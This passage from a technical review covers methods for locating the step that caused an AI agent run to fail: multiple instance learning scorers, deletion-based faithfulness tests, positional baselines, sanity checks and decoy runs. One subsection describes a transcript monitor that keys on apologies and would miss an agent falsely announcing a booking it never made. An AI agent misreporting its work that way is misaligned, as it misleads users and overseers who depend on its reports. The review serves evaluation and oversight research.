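Multiple instance learning usually treats instances as unordered and independent, but the steps of an agent run are ordered and depend on each other. A step can look bad only because an earlier one was bad, so SOAP passes blame back from later steps to earlier ones. Scoring prefixes instead of single steps avoids labelling a sensible reaction to bad information as a mistake, but it allows blame to collapse onto the last step, as Jia and colleagues saw with max pooling. They expect attention pooling to be prone to the same failure because it could put all its weight on the last prefix.

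Repaired errors can mislead training. If an agent enters a wrong booking number and corrects it in time, the successful outcome trains the model to treat entering a wrong number as harmless. Jia and colleagues suggest scoring the reasoning at each point after removing anything the solution has retracted, so that a fall in the error probability would mark a repair. This could work for mathematics, but an agent's actions can have effects that remain after the step is removed from the transcript, such as the charge for a ticket bought by mistake.

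Small errors that add up also break the rule, because the run fails although no single step would have been enough to cause the failure. Raff and Holt's two-signal test is a simple version of this, and mi-Net's failure on it shows that a model suited to single faults can go badly wrong. Heatmaps are also a poor way to report such a failure. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symb-xMIL* that highlighting influential regions doesn't explain how their evidence combines, and they look instead for readable rules that match the model's behaviour.

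Finally, some failures are omissions. If a passenger asks for a new flight and a refund, and the agent books the flight and stops, every step it took may be correct. The bag is then positive but contains no positive instance. We could label the last step, or the point where the agent should have requested the refund, but annotators would have to agree on that convention, and a model can't learn it from outcome labels.

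### Learning step scores from outcomes alone

Some researchers train a model to score steps directly, using only a label for the whole run. Their results depend heavily on how they check the scores.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a model to score the actions of simulated robots that must move without breaking a safety limit. The training data are a few recorded runs known to be unsafe and many unlabelled ones. The model gives each action a score between 0 and 1, where higher means less safe, and adds up the scores over a run, discounting later ones. Training pushes the average total for a group of unsafe runs above that for a group of unlabelled runs. A second model then learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is the run's total score and β is a setting.

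Burnwal and colleagues evaluate the method by how safely the resulting robot behaves, and report a median safety result 3.7 times better than the best alternative. This tests the robot's behaviour well, but it is only weak evidence that the step costs are right. The weight depends on the total C alone, so moving blame from one action to another within a complete run changes the weight only through the discount. The robot could therefore become safer even if the method assigned costs to the wrong actions.

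Jia and colleagues check the steps themselves. Their method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), replaces max pooling with a softer version. If pₜ is the error probability for the prefix ending at step t, the prediction for the whole solution is

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The setting α controls how evenly the weight is spread. Suppose a wrong solution has three steps, and a collapsed model gives its prefixes scores of 0, 0 and 1. Max pooling predicts an error with probability 1, so training has nothing left to correct. With α = 1, the predicted probability is only 0.58, so training keeps raising the earlier scores. It raises the scores of sound prefixes too, but similar prefixes in correct solutions hold those scores down. With α = 0.2, the predicted probability is already 0.99, so training raises the earlier scores much less strongly.

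Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the true labels are the unique best solution. The proof requires that no set of error-free instances be arbitrarily more common in wrong solutions than in right ones, which resembles the duck condition. If we scored single steps, an error message found only in failed runs would violate this requirement. The proof is about the best possible model, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge training may not reach.

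They tested the scores on ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the exact first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at finding no error in sound ones. They also had each model choose the best of several solutions to a problem, which only requires judging each solution as a whole. The table compares six methods applied to the same 7-billion-parameter model. All six get their supervision from final answers, some by restarting solutions from intermediate steps.

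| Method | Accuracy when choosing a solution | F1 for the first error |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 55.2% | 40.2 |
| SCAN | 54.2% | 29.1 |
| MathShepherd | 53.8% | 27.8 |
| PQM | 52.0% | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 49.6% | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 46.1% | 30.8 |

LCA is best at both choosing solutions and finding errors, but the methods ranked second and third at choosing solutions are the two worst at finding errors. This may be partly because Jia and colleagues tuned the thresholds of PQM, ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM on step labels, but not those of SCAN and MathShepherd, which rarely flagged an error on the harder problems.

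LCA did much better on easy problems than on hard ones, a difference its F1 doesn't show. It found the exact first error in 51.2% of flawed solutions to school arithmetic problems, but in only 11.3% of those in the hardest set. Jia and colleagues also used step labels to choose α. They tried 20 values on one of ProcessBench's four parts and kept the best, explaining that outcome labels couldn't support the choice. Without that part, LCA's lead over PQM falls from 2.1 points to 1.0, although with a smaller model it remains about 6 points ahead of the next best method.

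LCA did much better when Jia and colleagues trained another model on 30,000 solutions from a hand-annotated collection. Its average F1 was 64.3, close to that of a model trained on every step label. But the label for each solution recorded whether it contained any wrong step, which someone can know only by reading the steps. An agent's developer usually knows only whether the task succeeded. In a similar experiment on reasoning in 14 subjects, including law and physics, LCA located the first error in 75.6% of flawed solutions, but it also reported an error in 67% of the sound ones, compared with 64% for the model trained on step labels. The best α in these two experiments was 0.2 and 0.03, compared with 1.0 in the main one, so a developer with a new agent can't simply copy the setting.

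## What do tests that delete parts of the input measure?

Without location labels, researchers usually check attribution scores against the model the scores are meant to explain. They remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how much the model's prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, removing these parts should change the prediction more than removing other parts.

### Measuring the drop

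An early version, *pixel flipping*, works on black-and-white images. It switches the highest-scoring pixel from black to white or the reverse, then the next one, and records the prediction each time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs by filling small squares with random colours. Their measure is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), which is the average drop in the prediction:

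AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), summed over k = 0 to L

Here f(x₀) is the prediction for the original image, f(xₖ) is the prediction after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. The result is averaged over all images.

The same calculation works for an agent run. Suppose a model reads the transcript of a failed run and puts the probability of failure at 0.90. We remove three steps in the order an explanation ranks them, then start again and remove three in a random order:

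| Steps removed | Explanation's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the explanation's order, the drops are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, an average of 0.47. (The formula above also counts the drop of zero before any removal, which gives 0.35.) The random order gives an average drop of 0.18, which is 0.28 lower. Without this comparison, 0.47 would be hard to interpret, because some models change their prediction whenever anything is missing. Even established methods can do worse than a random order. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and MAPLE did so on average in a test that adds features back.

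*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two widely used measures. The *deletion curve* plots the prediction against the fraction of pixels removed, and a small area under it is good. The *insertion curve* starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in order of their scores, so a large area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid judging explanations by boxes that people draw. If a classifier recognizes a car by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is right about the classifier but scores badly against a box around the car. Deletion avoids this problem, and Sarpong and Commey consider it a strength that the measure is "entirely model-internal". But this also means that a good deletion score is no evidence that an explanation highlights the car.

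### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with grey holes in it looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's score may fall for that reason, whether or not the holes cover anything important.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

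Their remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), has three stages:

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger fall means a better explanation.

Researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst order looked informative. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

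In ROAR tests on three photograph datasets, three common attribution methods did no better than a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy versions of a score map, did far better. The experiments required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

Besides taking computing time, ROAR has the drawback that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the scores explain. Scorer B in the rebooking example relies only on the error message at step 4, so an explanation that names step 4 is right about B. If we delete step 4 from all 100 runs and train a new scorer, it can learn to use the wrong booking number at step 3 and still predict every outcome. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the correct explanation of B fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed, so they test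 several levels of removal. Agent transcripts repeat a lot of information, so this problem is likely to be worse for them than for photographs.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Anyone running a deletion test must choose what replaces the deleted parts and the order in which to delete them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether these choices affect which attribution method scores best. They used 10,000 small photographs to compare four methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

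A method called gradient × input had the largest AOPC when the filler was the average colour, and SHAP had the largest when the filler was random colours. The researchers then removed the *lowest*-scoring pixels first, which should barely change the prediction if the explanation is good. The ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large patches of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

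The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which TraceElephant used to measure agreement between annotators, here measures how consistent the methods' ranking is across images. It never exceeded 0.48 in any setting, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method that ranks best on average may therefore give a poor explanation of the particular image or failed run that someone wants to understand.

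Tomsett and colleagues used one classifier and one image dataset, and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Later work found similar instability elsewhere.

### When the gaps reveal the label

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced much of the inconsistency to the shape of the removed area. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side. A retrained classifier can use the position of the hole to get the answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation gets a bad score.

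To see how much the shapes reveal, the researchers trained a classifier on the *masks* alone, which record where pixels are missing but contain none of the picture. It reached almost 80% accuracy on a ten-class task, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

They describe the leak with *mutual information* I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the correct label, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling:

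I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a retrained classifier can learn about the label. The test is supposed to measure I(C; x′ | M), the part that comes from the picture's contents. I(C; M) is what the mask reveals about the label, and I(C; M | x′) cancels it only if the mask is hard to make out in the filled picture. A single filler colour makes the holes obvious, so I(C; M | x′) cancels almost none of I(C; M).

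Their method, *remove and debias* (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the holes much harder to spot. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scoring first. When a fixed colour filled the removed pixels, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, or no agreement. With the new filler it was 0.61. Retraining also became unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or more. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

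Gaps in transcripts can reveal the outcome in the same way. If an explanation tends to remove the tool reply from failed runs and the closing message from successful ones, a retrained predictor can tell failed runs from successful ones by where the gap is. ROAD's filler doesn't work for transcripts because text can't be averaged the way neighbouring pixels can. A language model could write a plausible replacement step, but that step might add evidence that the original run didn't contain.

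### No neutral filler

ROAD made the rankings more consistent, but they may still be wrong. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a better score after blurring must come from the test.

The filler affects the ranking even for the simplest models. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a linear model, filling with zeros makes one group of attribution methods optimal, while adding random noise makes another optimal.

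Suppose a predictor's failure score is three times the number of error messages plus the number of retries, and a run has one error message and six retries. Setting each count to zero lowers the score by 3 for the error message and by 6 for the retries, so the retries appear to matter more. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each count raises the score by an average of 1.5 for the error message and 0.5 for the retries, so the error message appears to matter more. Setting a count to zero measures how much it contributed to this score, while adding a random amount measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that count.

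Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier and found that deletion rankings changed greatly with the filler. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real photographs. No existing filler they tested both removed the information and kept the image familiar to the classifier. The new filler they designed for each classifier improves this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

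According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also gives better scores to maps that highlight a few regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread over more of the image. Some researchers now train explanations to do well on both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimizes the areas under the two curves and evaluates the result with two fillers, because the scores are sensitive to the choice of filler. Once developers have optimized a method for a score, a high score is weaker evidence that the method is good in other ways. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore optimizes the insertion curve and then examines the model's internal calculations, since the retained pixels might produce the same prediction through different calculations.

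### Time series, the nearest relatives of a transcript

A time series is more like a transcript than a photograph is, because its parts come in order and often only the whole series has a label. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) treats each series as a bag and each time point as an instance. Its framework, MILLET, makes a prediction at every time point and combines these predictions into one for the series.

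They evaluate it with *AOPCR*, the average drop minus that of a random order:

AOPCR = (1/3) Σ (AOPC(explanation) − AOPC(random order r)), summed over r = 1 to 3

To save time, they remove points in blocks of 5% and stop at half the series. The remaining points keep their original position numbers, so the model still receives the 21st point as the 21st when the 20 before it are gone. A test on transcripts should likewise keep the original step numbers.

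On 85 public datasets with no labels for individual points, AOPCR was the only one of their two measures they could use. They also built an artificial dataset of web traffic in which they knew where each pattern was, and there they could compare AOPCR with a location score that rewards an explanation for ranking the true points first:

| Network and explanation | AOPCR | Location score |
|---|---|---|
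| InceptionTime, MILLET | 13.19 | 0.704 |
| InceptionTime, CAM | 12.47 | 0.707 |
| FCN, MILLET (highest AOPCR) | 14.52 | 0.532 |
| FCN, CAM | 12.78 | 0.532 |

With InceptionTime, different methods ranked first on the two measures, though the difference in location scores was tiny. With FCN, MILLET led in AOPCR but did no better on location. Early and colleagues suggest that MILLET marks only some of the points in a pattern, such as the start and end of a drop in traffic. Removing those few points is enough to change the prediction, even though they don't cover the whole drop.

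In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) examined the disagreement more thoroughly. They hid one pattern at a random place in each series of 150 points, trained two kinds of network on eight such datasets, and applied three attribution methods. Nearly all the networks classified very well, but the deletion scores and the location scores often contradicted each other about which class had the better explanations, and the two were only weakly correlated. The patterns were simple and confined to one stretch of the series, so this should have been an easy case.

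The scores also differed between classes, an effect *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) had raised earlier. In seven of the eight datasets, explanations located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. A failure predictor's classes are failure and success, so an average over all runs could hide poor explanations of the failures.

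Researchers still rely on the test. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports AOPC under three removal rules. Under one of them, its method beat three others on four of the five medical prediction models. On the fifth, it scored 0.016 while one competitor scored 0.071, so a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

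### Deleting steps from a transcript

Suppose we delete step 4, the error message, from a failed rebooking run. Scorer B changes its prediction from failure to success, even though the passenger is still booked on the old flight, so an explanation that blames step 4 gets the best possible deletion score. Deleting step 3, the decisive step where the agent entered the wrong booking number, doesn't change the prediction, so an explanation that blames step 3 gets no credit.

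Deleting a step changes only what the predictor reads. The later steps stay as the agent wrote them, including those that respond to the deleted step. Finding out what the agent would have done without that step requires a different experiment, in which the agent continues from an altered version of the run.

Even as a test of the predictor, deleting steps raises some practical problems:

- A tool call without a reply, or a reply without a call, rarely occurs in real transcripts. The predictor may treat the gap itself as a sign of failure.
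- Later steps often repeat earlier ones. If the agent's closing message mentions the wrong booking number, deleting the tool call doesn't remove the number from the transcript.
- If a predictor detects a failure from a missing booking confirmation, deleting steps may never lower its prediction.
- Dropping a step's vector removes less than deleting its text and having the model read the run again, because the vectors of later steps still carry information from that step.

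SOAP and OAT score steps without predicting whether the run failed. To apply a deletion test to them, we would have to add a failure predictor, and the result would depend on that predictor as much as on the step scores.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs a deletion test on text, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's answer flips. It notes that if the test measured the change in probability instead, one of the attribution methods should in theory score best, because that method computes its scores by zeroing parts of the input and measuring the same change. Similarly, a tool that scores each step by deleting it and measuring how a failure predictor's output changes would have an advantage in a deletion test that uses the same predictor, whether or not the tool found the agent's mistake.

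### Debugging the monitor

Deletion tests are useful when we want to understand the predictor itself. Suppose a *monitor* reads an agent's transcript and raises an alarm when the run is going wrong. It gives a set of failed runs an average failure probability of 0.90. Deleting the agent's closing apology lowers this to 0.25, while deleting the wrong tool call lowers it only to 0.88. The monitor appears to be detecting apologies. It will probably miss an agent that announces a booking it never made, and it can't raise the alarm until the run is over.

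The developer can check this suspicion without step labels, for example by collecting failed runs that end confidently and successful runs that contain an apology, then counting the monitor's mistakes on them. Outcome labels are enough because the check tests whether the monitor predicts outcomes, and the runs are real, with nothing deleted. If the suspicion is right, adding such runs to the training data may help, much as photographs of empty lakes help a duck classifier.

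Deletion tests are also useful for explaining false alarms. When a monitor stops a run that was going well, there is no faulty step to find, and the developer only needs to know which text set off the alarm. Deleting one step at a time is a reasonable way to look for it, provided the answer stays the same when the developer replaces the step with neutral text instead of deleting it.

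## What score can a method earn with no real evidence?

SOAP found the labelled step in about 48% of the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When. Whether that is good depends on what a method could score without finding any errors. Four controls help us find out: comparing the tool with a rule that ignores the run, applying the tool to a model with random weights, refitting it on shuffled labels, and giving it runs that didn't fail. A high score from the rule, or from the tool in the other three cases, is a warning that the tool may score well without finding errors.

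### Always marking the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the picture, so Choe and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the image and always gives the same score map, a round blob at the centre. The resulting box was correct in 52.5% of ImageNet photographs and 59.7% of bird photographs. CAM, which does use the image, averaged 63.5% and 68.8% in the same tests, a gain of only about 9 points on the birds.

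MaxBoxAcc uses the best threshold for each method, so the rule gets the most favourable size for its central box, but CAM gets the same advantage.

### Always naming the last step

For agent runs, the equivalent is a rule that always picks the same position. Naagarajan and Streif tested such rules on SILENT-Bench, their collection of customer-service runs in a simulated airline and shop. The table compares how often the last step was the labelled one with the accuracy of a tool that uses evidence from the run. For the three Llama agents, the tool picks the step where the agent's activations are furthest from those in successful runs. For the Gemma and Qwen agents, a language model reads the transcript and picks a step.

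| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Always the last step | Tool that reads the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 32% |

The labelling rule explains most of this. If one of the agent's actions made the goal unreachable, that action gets the label. Most of these failures have no such action because the agent gives up. The label then goes to the step where the agent handed the customer to a human, or to its last tool call, and both are usually at the end. The Qwen agent made more harmful changes to the database, so naming the last step works less well for its failures. Some runs are also very short. In the first row, 14 of the 34 failures have only one step, and a random guess is right half the time across the row.

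Naagarajan and Streif also scored the positional rules on only those failures where replaying the database changes confirmed a harmful action. The best rule was right 44% of the time, and a random guess 42.5%. The test covered 38 runs, so the rule's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. Confirmed cases were also a minority, making up 39 of 257 failures in SILENT-Bench and 66 of 596 in a second, larger set of runs.

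A tool can also score badly because its definition of blame differs from the one used for the labels. Mistral 24B, a language model asked to name the decisive step, matched 41% of the labels in the first row of the table. When the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, it matched 85%, still below the 88% matched by always naming the last step.

### Calculating positional lift

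Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the best positional rule's accuracy from the tool's. The difference is the *positional lift*:

L = accuracy of the tool − accuracy of the best positional rule

The calculation needs only the step labels and the tool's answers:

1. Score three rules on every run: always the first step, always the middle one and always the last. Also work out the accuracy of a random guess, which is the average of 1/n over runs with n steps.
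2. Divide the runs into two halves at random. Use one half to choose the best of the three rules and the other to measure its accuracy. Repeat this with many random divisions and average the results. Choosing and measuring on the same runs would make the rule look slightly too good.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the tool's. Calculate a margin of error by resampling the runs, and test whether the tool beats the rule on the same runs by more than luck would allow.
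4. When comparing several tools or datasets, correct for the number of tests. A tool gets credit only if its lift is still clearly positive.

Suppose an airline agent has 40 failed runs of eight steps each, and the labelled step is the last one in 24 of them. A rule that always names the last step scores 60%, and a random guess scores 12.5% on average. Tool A finds the labelled step in 26 runs, or 65%, a lift of 5 points over the rule. Only the tool is right in six runs, and only the rule is right in four. If each of those ten runs were decided by a coin toss, the tool would win at least six about 38% of the time. Its 65% is therefore no evidence that it can find errors.

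Tool B finds the labelled step in all 16 runs where that step isn't the last one, and misses it in the other 24. Its accuracy is 40% and its lift is −20 points, even though it clearly uses the content of the runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore treat a positive lift as evidence that a tool used the content, but don't treat a negative one as evidence that it didn't.

A positive lift doesn't prove that a tool finds the step that caused the failure. A tool could beat every positional rule by reading the run and always blaming the first error message, even if that message is only a symptom.

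### Which tools beat the positional rules?

Naagarajan and Streif applied the calculation to 30 combinations of tool and dataset, using 14 sets of runs or solutions from five benchmarks. Only six combinations had a clearly positive lift after correction, and in all six a language model was looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. These six results show that the calculation can detect real skill. For example, Qwen 7B found the first wrong step in 52% of flawed solutions to school arithmetic problems, compared with 19% for the best positional rule.

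None of the tools tested on agent transcripts passed. GPT-4o did worst on TRAIL, a collection of 143 long agent runs in which people marked the errors. It never named the exact step, though it came within two steps in 18% of runs.

These were mostly simple prompts and word-based scores, so the result is weak evidence about the best available tools. Naagarajan and Streif also compared ten published results on Who&When with the positional rules, and six passed. The best was RAFFLES, in which language models propose a faulty step and then check the proposal. It scored 51.6% on the CaptainAgent runs, where always naming the first step scores 15.9%. The best original result from Zhang and colleagues on these runs was 25.4%, which didn't clearly beat that rule. Their best on the Magentic-One runs was 8.6%, below the 12.1% for always naming the last step.

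A method's lift also depends on which rules are included. On the CaptainAgent runs, always naming the *second* step scores 26.0%, more than the best original result. Including this rule cuts GPT-4o's lift on these runs from 14 points to 4. RAFFLES still leads by more than 25 points.

### Position, length and SOAP

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with blaming the longest step, the shortest step or a random step, but not with blaming a fixed position. The table combines their results for Qwen3.5-9B with the fixed-position scores from Naagarajan and Streif, who chose the step number using one half of the runs and tested it on the other.

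| Method | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Shortest step | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Longest step | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Best fixed step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| OAT | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP without rescoring | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP scores well above every simple rule on both parts. OAT's first choice does worse than a fixed step number on both, but OAT was trained on a different benchmark and the fixed number was chosen using labels. The two studies split the runs differently, so we can't compare the answers run by run, but SOAP's lead of about 21 points over the fixed step number is too large for the different splits to explain.

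The longest step is a surprisingly strong rule on the Magentic-One runs. Its 19.5% is higher than the 16.1% from ErrorProbe with GPT-5.

SOAP's results with random directions suggested that it might rely on the length of a step's vector. Blaming the step with the shortest vector scores 14.3% on the CaptainAgent runs and 26.4% on the Magentic-One runs. To test this, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to the same length and chose the band of directions again. Without rescoring of blame, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 35.4% on the CaptainAgent runs and from 33.3% to 23.0% on the Magentic-One runs. Nearly a third of the score on the Magentic-One runs, which are longer, therefore depended on vector length. The remaining score still beats every simple rule in the table.

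They also tested whether passing blame backwards helps only because mistakes tend to come early. On the CaptainAgent runs, a fixed penalty for later steps, used in place of the attention weights, raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.7%. The attention weights raised it to 47.6%, so using them helps beyond favouring early steps. On CORRECT-ERROR, the larger collection of mostly short runs, the two were nearly tied, at 61.6% with the penalty and 61.8% with attention. They don't report this comparison for the Magentic-One runs.

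### Explaining a model with random weights

A tool can beat the positional rules without depending on anything the examined model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The randomized classifier can't recognize anything, so a saliency map that explained the trained one should change.

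Plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM. Guided backpropagation, which traces the prediction back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Such a map may outline a duck well simply because it picks up outlines in the photograph, as an edge detector would.

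Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. If every picture shows one white digit on a black background, a map can highlight little besides the digit. Maps of the trained and random models may then look alike even if the method responds properly to the model. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the earlier conclusions might be due to the tasks rather than the methods.

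Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise can help a tool pass the test. A tool usually scores better when the two maps are less similar, and noise lowers similarity, so a tool that returned new random numbers every time would pass easily. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers largely preserves which signals from the lower layers are strong. Those signals still contribute most to the output, so a faithful map can stay partly the same.

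In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the test. One version averages out the noise before comparing maps. Another randomizes the whole model and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of how similar the maps are. These changes make the test more reliable, but passing it still shows only that the map depends on the model. Scorer B detects error messages, so an accurate map of it would point to the wrong step for someone fixing the agent, even though the map would change completely if B's weights were randomized.

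For agent runs, we could give SOAP a reading model with random weights. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test with random directions went only part of the way, since a trained model still produced the vectors. A fully random model might also score above chance. SOAP averages the vectors of a step's tokens and gives more blame to steps that extend less far along its chosen directions. Suppose each token's value x along a direction is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For a step of n tokens, the average squared length along that direction is then

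E[((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n)²] = σ²/n

The vector for a 400-token step would have a quarter of the squared length of the vector for a 100-token step, and so about four times the score. SOAP would therefore tend to blame the step with the most tokens, which is the correct step in about 19% of the CaptainAgent runs. Real token vectors aren't independent, so the effect would probably be weaker. Still, we should measure the random model's accuracy rather than assume that it equals the 12% for a random guess.

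### Shuffling the outcome labels

In their second test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made the labels meaningless by shuffling them among the training images. They then trained a new classifier on the shuffled data and compared its maps with the original classifier's.

The same test works for any tool that learns from outcome labels. In the rebooking example, 40 of 100 runs contain a wrong booking number and an error message, and those 40 fail. If we shuffle the outcome labels, about 16 of those 40 runs will be labelled "failure", as will about 24 of the 60 clean runs. The failure rate is then about 40% with or without an error message, so the shuffled labels give no reason to blame any step.

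A flexible model can memorize shuffled labels, perhaps by using passengers' names, so we should compare the refitted tools on new runs. A tool that learned from the outcomes should lose the part of its step accuracy that came from them. It may keep whatever came from position, step length or a general sense of what errors look like. To allow for luck, we can repeat the shuffle m times and count the number b of refitted tools that do at least as well as the original. The probability of such a result by chance is then about

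p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 99 shuffles and no refitted tool as good as the original, p is 0.01.

Without step labels we can't measure step accuracy, but we can count how often the original and refitted tools blame the same step. If they nearly always agree, the outcomes had little effect on which step the tool blames.

Shuffling outcomes across all runs can be misleading because failed and successful runs may differ in length. In a larger set of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length alone ranked a failed airline run above a successful one 74% of the time. For shop runs the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. A tool might lose accuracy after shuffling only because it can no longer learn that long runs tend to fail. Shuffling outcomes only among runs of similar length in the same domain preserves that link, so any remaining loss reflects what the tool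 learned from the outcomes beyond length.

Scorer B also passes this test, because it learned from real outcomes that error messages predict failure and would not learn this from shuffled ones. The test therefore doesn't distinguish it from scorer A, which blames the wrong booking number.

Mixing successful runs into SOAP's reference barely changed its accuracy. This suggests that its answers depend little on the outcome labels, though the answers may still be correct.

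### Successful runs as decoys

A language model that only reads a transcript and names a step isn't fitted to outcome labels, so we can't test it by refitting. We can instead mix successful runs in with the failures and check whether it blames a step in the successful ones.

Shen and colleagues did this with runs of a coding agent. As decoys, they chose ten successful runs from tasks the agent sometimes fails, so that easy tasks wouldn't give the decoys away. Each reader could answer that there was no mistake. Five OpenAI models read all the transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background read 30 of the failures and the same ten decoys, without being told the outcomes.

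| Reader | Blamed a step in a failed run | Blamed a step in a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra blamed a step in almost every transcript, including all ten successful runs by a second, weaker agent. The two models gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 transcripts from the first agent, so their results don't count as two independent findings.

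Ten decoys are too few to measure a rate precisely. By Wilson's method, 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate between 49% and 94%, and 1 out of 10 with a rate between 2% and 40%. The gap between these judges and the human is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Differences in procedure may explain some of the gap. The human and Claude read the transcripts as static pages, and Claude was also asked to note alternative answers and its confidence.

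Blaming a step in a successful run isn't always an error. The instructions asked for the earliest mistake, and an agent can make a mistake, repair it and succeed. Naming that mistake would be correct under the "first false claim" definition but wrong under the decisive-step definition, because the run didn't fail. To use decoys fairly, we have to tell the reader which definition applies.

A reader could also pass by never blaming anything, so the two columns need to be read together. Claude found no mistake in 11 of the 30 failures, and the human found none in 7. Even a reader who does well on both columns may name the wrong step. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent around some of the blamed steps. Its chance of success hadn't fallen at 9 of the 12 steps they tested for Claude, or at 5 of the 10 they tested for the human.

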